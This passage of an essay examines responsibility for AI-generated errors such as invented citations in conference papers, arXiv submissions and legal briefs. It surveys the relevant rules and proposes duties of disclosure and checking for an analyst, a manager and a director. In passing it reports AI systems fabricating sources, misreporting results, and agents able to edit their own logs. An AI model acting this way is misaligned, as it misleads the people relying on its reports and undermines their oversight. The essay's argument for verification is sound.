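Conferences disagree about how serious an invented reference is. The programme chairs of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the doubtful references, and people confirmed that the sources did not exist. ACL later decided that the authors must use the normal resubmission process. The NeurIPS board was more lenient about the 53 papers in which GPTZero had found invented references, saying their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS requires authors to state how they used AI and to attest that they followed its rules.

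The preprint server arXiv announced a harsher penalty in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI system's output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Such evidence includes an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the AI system to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that "each author takes full responsibility for all its contents", Research Information reports.

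In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) about some exceptions. Coauthors are not jointly responsible if someone listed them without their consent. arXiv would leave it to a collaboration of thousands to identify and punish the member who posted the paper.

These exceptions are sensible, but a team of five has no similar exception, even though its statistician may know as little about the reference list as a physicist in a huge collaboration does. Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams, so the ban will often apply to people whose careers would suffer most from a lost year.

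A fairer rule would separate correcting the record from punishing people. A conference can withdraw a paper with false references whether or not every author was at fault, because readers should not rely on it. A year's ban is a punishment and should depend on what each author did. Penalties can reach people who were not at fault. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, ICML, another machine learning conference, reports rejecting 497 papers because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on using AI in their reviews. The reviewers had explicitly agreed to those rules, but many of the papers presumably had coauthors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

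### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It is guidance, and what binds lawyers depends on their own state's rules. Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)* reports that the opinion's text had not changed by October 2026.

The ABA holds lawyers "fully responsible" for their work, regardless of how much of the AI output they review. It says the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a contract-summarising tool on a smaller set of documents and found it accurate need not always review every later document by hand. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff are trained and use it properly. Lawyers also have supervisory duties when they rely on outside AI providers.

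This is more useful than just saying that humans are responsible, because it gives managers something to do before anything goes wrong. Courts have enforced similar duties. According to NYSBA, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over an unchecked AI-generated brief, partly because he had not properly supervised the associate who drafted it.

Some states went further in 2026. In January, Colorado's Supreme Court added a statement that AI does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities to its professional rules. California revised its guidance in May to cover AI agents, and its governor signed a law on September 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The law bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. From January 2027, it will also require them to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material and to disclose AI use in court filings, according to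 Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*.

An earlier version of the California bill barred any citation that "the attorney responsible" for the filing had not personally read and verified. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that legislators changed "the" to "an". The new wording apparently lets any one of several responsible lawyers do the checking. That avoids duplicated work, but each lawyer in *Lacey* thought another had checked the citations. The law would work better if the filing had to name the person who read the cases.

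### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts much more of the burden on developers. Under Article 14, they must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it from running. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This partly addresses Elish's concern, since an overseer without the power to intervene does not satisfy the law.

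But the Act's high-risk category excludes most of the cases in which AI falsehoods have caused trouble so far. It includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool or a chatbot that drafts a scientific article. The health agency's briefing would probably fall outside it too, because it concerns a whole programme rather than an individual patient's right to care. The oversight duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

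A separate EU law on defective products, which member countries must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the agency recover its $3 million.

| Rule | Who carries the burden | What the developer must do | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rules on AI | Authors, plus reviewers and editors who use AI | Nothing | ICMJE added a section on AI in January |
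| Conference rejections | All of a paper's authors | Nothing | ACL rejected over 100 accepted papers |
| arXiv's one-year ban | Every author who agreed to be listed | Nothing | Announced in May |
| ABA Opinion 512 | The lawyer, supervisors and managers | Nothing directly, though lawyers must take care over providers | None to the text; some states added their own rules |
| California's SB 574 | Lawyers, including one who has read each citation | Nothing | Signed in September; applies from January 2027 |
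| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers, then organisations that use the system | Make effective oversight possible, for high-risk systems only | Due to apply from August, subject to the proposed delay |

Most of these bodies have no authority over AI companies, so they naturally regulate their own members. But some duties make sense only for the developer, who can measure how often a system misreports its work and can stop an agent from editing its own logs. A developer who falsely advertises that a tool checks its own citations deserves part of the blame for the consequences. Users still have to check the output, because the developer of a general-purpose system cannot know that someone will spend $3 million because of one paragraph.

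### Is unchecked use reckless?

The American definition of recklessness requires indifference to a known risk. A researcher who trusted an AI system in good faith has a weaker defence than Kreipke, who said he trusted his collaborators. Most colleagues are honest, and someone who has worked with a colleague for years has evidence of that. But AI systems are known to invent sources and misreport results, and a user can check their output without suspecting anyone of lying.

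In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) similarly argues that authors of NeurIPS papers who use AI for their references and leave no time to check them either do not understand the errors these systems make or do not consider accuracy a priority. Machine learning researchers can rarely claim that they do not understand these errors.

Judges have disagreed about how widely known the risk is. In *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Agency*, a 2026 case that NYSBA describes, a federal appeals court did no more than reprimand a lawyer for misleading AI-generated material, because the court had never warned the bar about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. The majority's leniency will be harder to justify each year, since lawyers and researchers have now had many warnings.

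People also cannot escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had supplied was real, and it said yes. Vaquill AI reports that the judge found bad faith, based partly on "acts of conscious avoidance". Reading "known risk" to include such avoidance would remove much of the incentive not to look.

But leaving a sentence unchecked is not always reckless. Jessica describes a friend who, just before a deadline, gave an AI system a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix the formatting. The system added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. Someone who asks only for formatting has less reason to expect an invented source than someone who asks for sources. The friend was careless not to read the final list, but "indifferent" seems too strong for a first mistake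 of this kind.

A researcher who has compared an agent's reports with its logs 50 times and found no discrepancy is not indifferent to the risk, even if the 51st report is wrong. Agents are worth testing this way because those in Lee and colleagues' study differed so much in reliability. If AI systems become more reliable than human colleagues, relying on them will no longer be easier to condemn than relying on a person.

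Even a reckless author is less blameworthy than one who lies. ACL calls using an automated system to generate false citations "equally unacceptable" to fabricating them. Both may harm readers equally, but Stapel knew his data were invented and the agency's analyst did not.

### When the receiver was not told

The manager in the example did not know that an AI agent had written the briefing, and so was closer to the statistician in the blood study, who received a file from an apparently honest colleague. In *Lacey*, Wilner wrote that Copeland had put other lawyers in harm's way by sending them AI-generated research without disclosing its origin. The analyst did the same to the manager and should bear more of the blame.

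This excuse is getting weaker, though. ICMJE describes the use of AI in publishing as ubiquitous, so a manager in 2026 should expect that many briefings contain AI-generated text. The manager can ask whether AI was used in a few seconds and without accusing anyone, especially if they ask about every briefing. A manager who asks and is deceived is hardly to blame. If the manager never asks, they have missed an easy precaution, but have still done less wrong than the analyst, who knew the answer.

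### Does checking cost more than the tool saves?

AI systems can still save time under these duties. Suppose an analysis would take the analyst 20 hours by hand and one hour with the agent. Repeating all of the agent's work would take more time than the agent saved, but comparing the three main figures with the logs and opening the 12 references might take two hours, which still saves 17. If even a limited check takes longer than the tool saves, the analyst should do the work by hand. People may skip the check when a mistake would hardly matter, as in a note about meeting rooms.

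People later in the chain have a better excuse for missing fabrications. *HalluCitation Matters* notes that conference reviewers must often judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in limited time, and may face penalties if they are late. Moderators at arXiv are struggling too. Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October despite a cap on authors. It would be unfair to blame a volunteer moderator for missing one false reference among so many papers.

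The same numbers make penalties hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few of the thousands of offending papers each year, he said, authors would have little reason to stop.

In Dömötör and colleagues' model of shared punishment, the junior scientist cheats less if the senior checks more often. An AI system has no such reason to improve, so suppose it produces a false result 10% of the time, however often the senior checks. With the earlier figures, in which an honest paper is worth 0.4 to the senior, she will check only if she loses more than about 1.25 on average from completing a false paper. A loss of 0.4 was enough when the junior could respond to her checks. This suggests that the more reliable the tool is, the larger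 the penalty needed to make anyone check it, which strengthens the case for making the check part of somebody's job.

### Dividing the duties among three people

The agency could require people to disclose which material came from an AI system, keep the records behind it, name who checked what, and check again after any warning.

| Duty | Analyst | Manager | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the origin | States which parts the agent produced | Asks if there is no statement, and keeps it in the shortened version | Reads the statement before approving the money |
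| Keep records | Saves the data, instructions, code and logs where the agent cannot edit them | Keeps the six-page version | Keeps the page on which the decision rested |
| Name who checked what | Compares the main figures with the logs and opens the references | Traces the 18% to the logs without the analyst's help | Confirms that someone other than the analyst has checked the 18% |
| Check again after a warning | Rechecks everything from the same run | Holds the briefing and tells the director | Delays the decision or reopens it |

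The disclosure can be short. The analyst might write: "An AI agent did this analysis and drafted the text. I compared the three main figures with its logs and opened all 12 references. Nobody has checked how it merged the hospital records." This is more useful than the label "AI-assisted" because the manager can see what still needs checking.

In the original story, the analyst deserves most of the blame because they knew about the agent, had the logs and told nobody. An investigator could reasonably call this reckless. The manager is less to blame but should have asked where the 18% came from. The manager also cut the briefing to one page, which removed the references that might have alerted the director. The director had little chance of finding the error personally, but $3 million is enough to justify asking who had checked the figure. The director must also explain the mistake to the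 public and decide what to do about the visits.

Small changes to the story would shift the blame. If the analyst had disclosed the agent's role and the manager had deleted the note to save space, the manager would be more at fault for misleading the director. If the analyst had asked for time to check and the manager had refused, the manager would deserve most of the blame.

Suppose instead that the director's assistant cannot find the invented trial and asks about it. An analyst who just deletes that reference and sends the briefing back repeats the mistake Lacey's lawyers made when they refiled their brief. The 18% came from the same run of the same agent, so the missing trial casts doubt on it too. Once the assistant has asked, the analyst cannot plausibly claim not to know about the risk.

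Finally, suppose everyone performed these duties and the figures matched the logs, but the agent had merged the hospital records incorrectly. The analyst had written that nobody had checked the merge. The director read the note and approved the money anyway, so the director cannot blame the analyst for the result.
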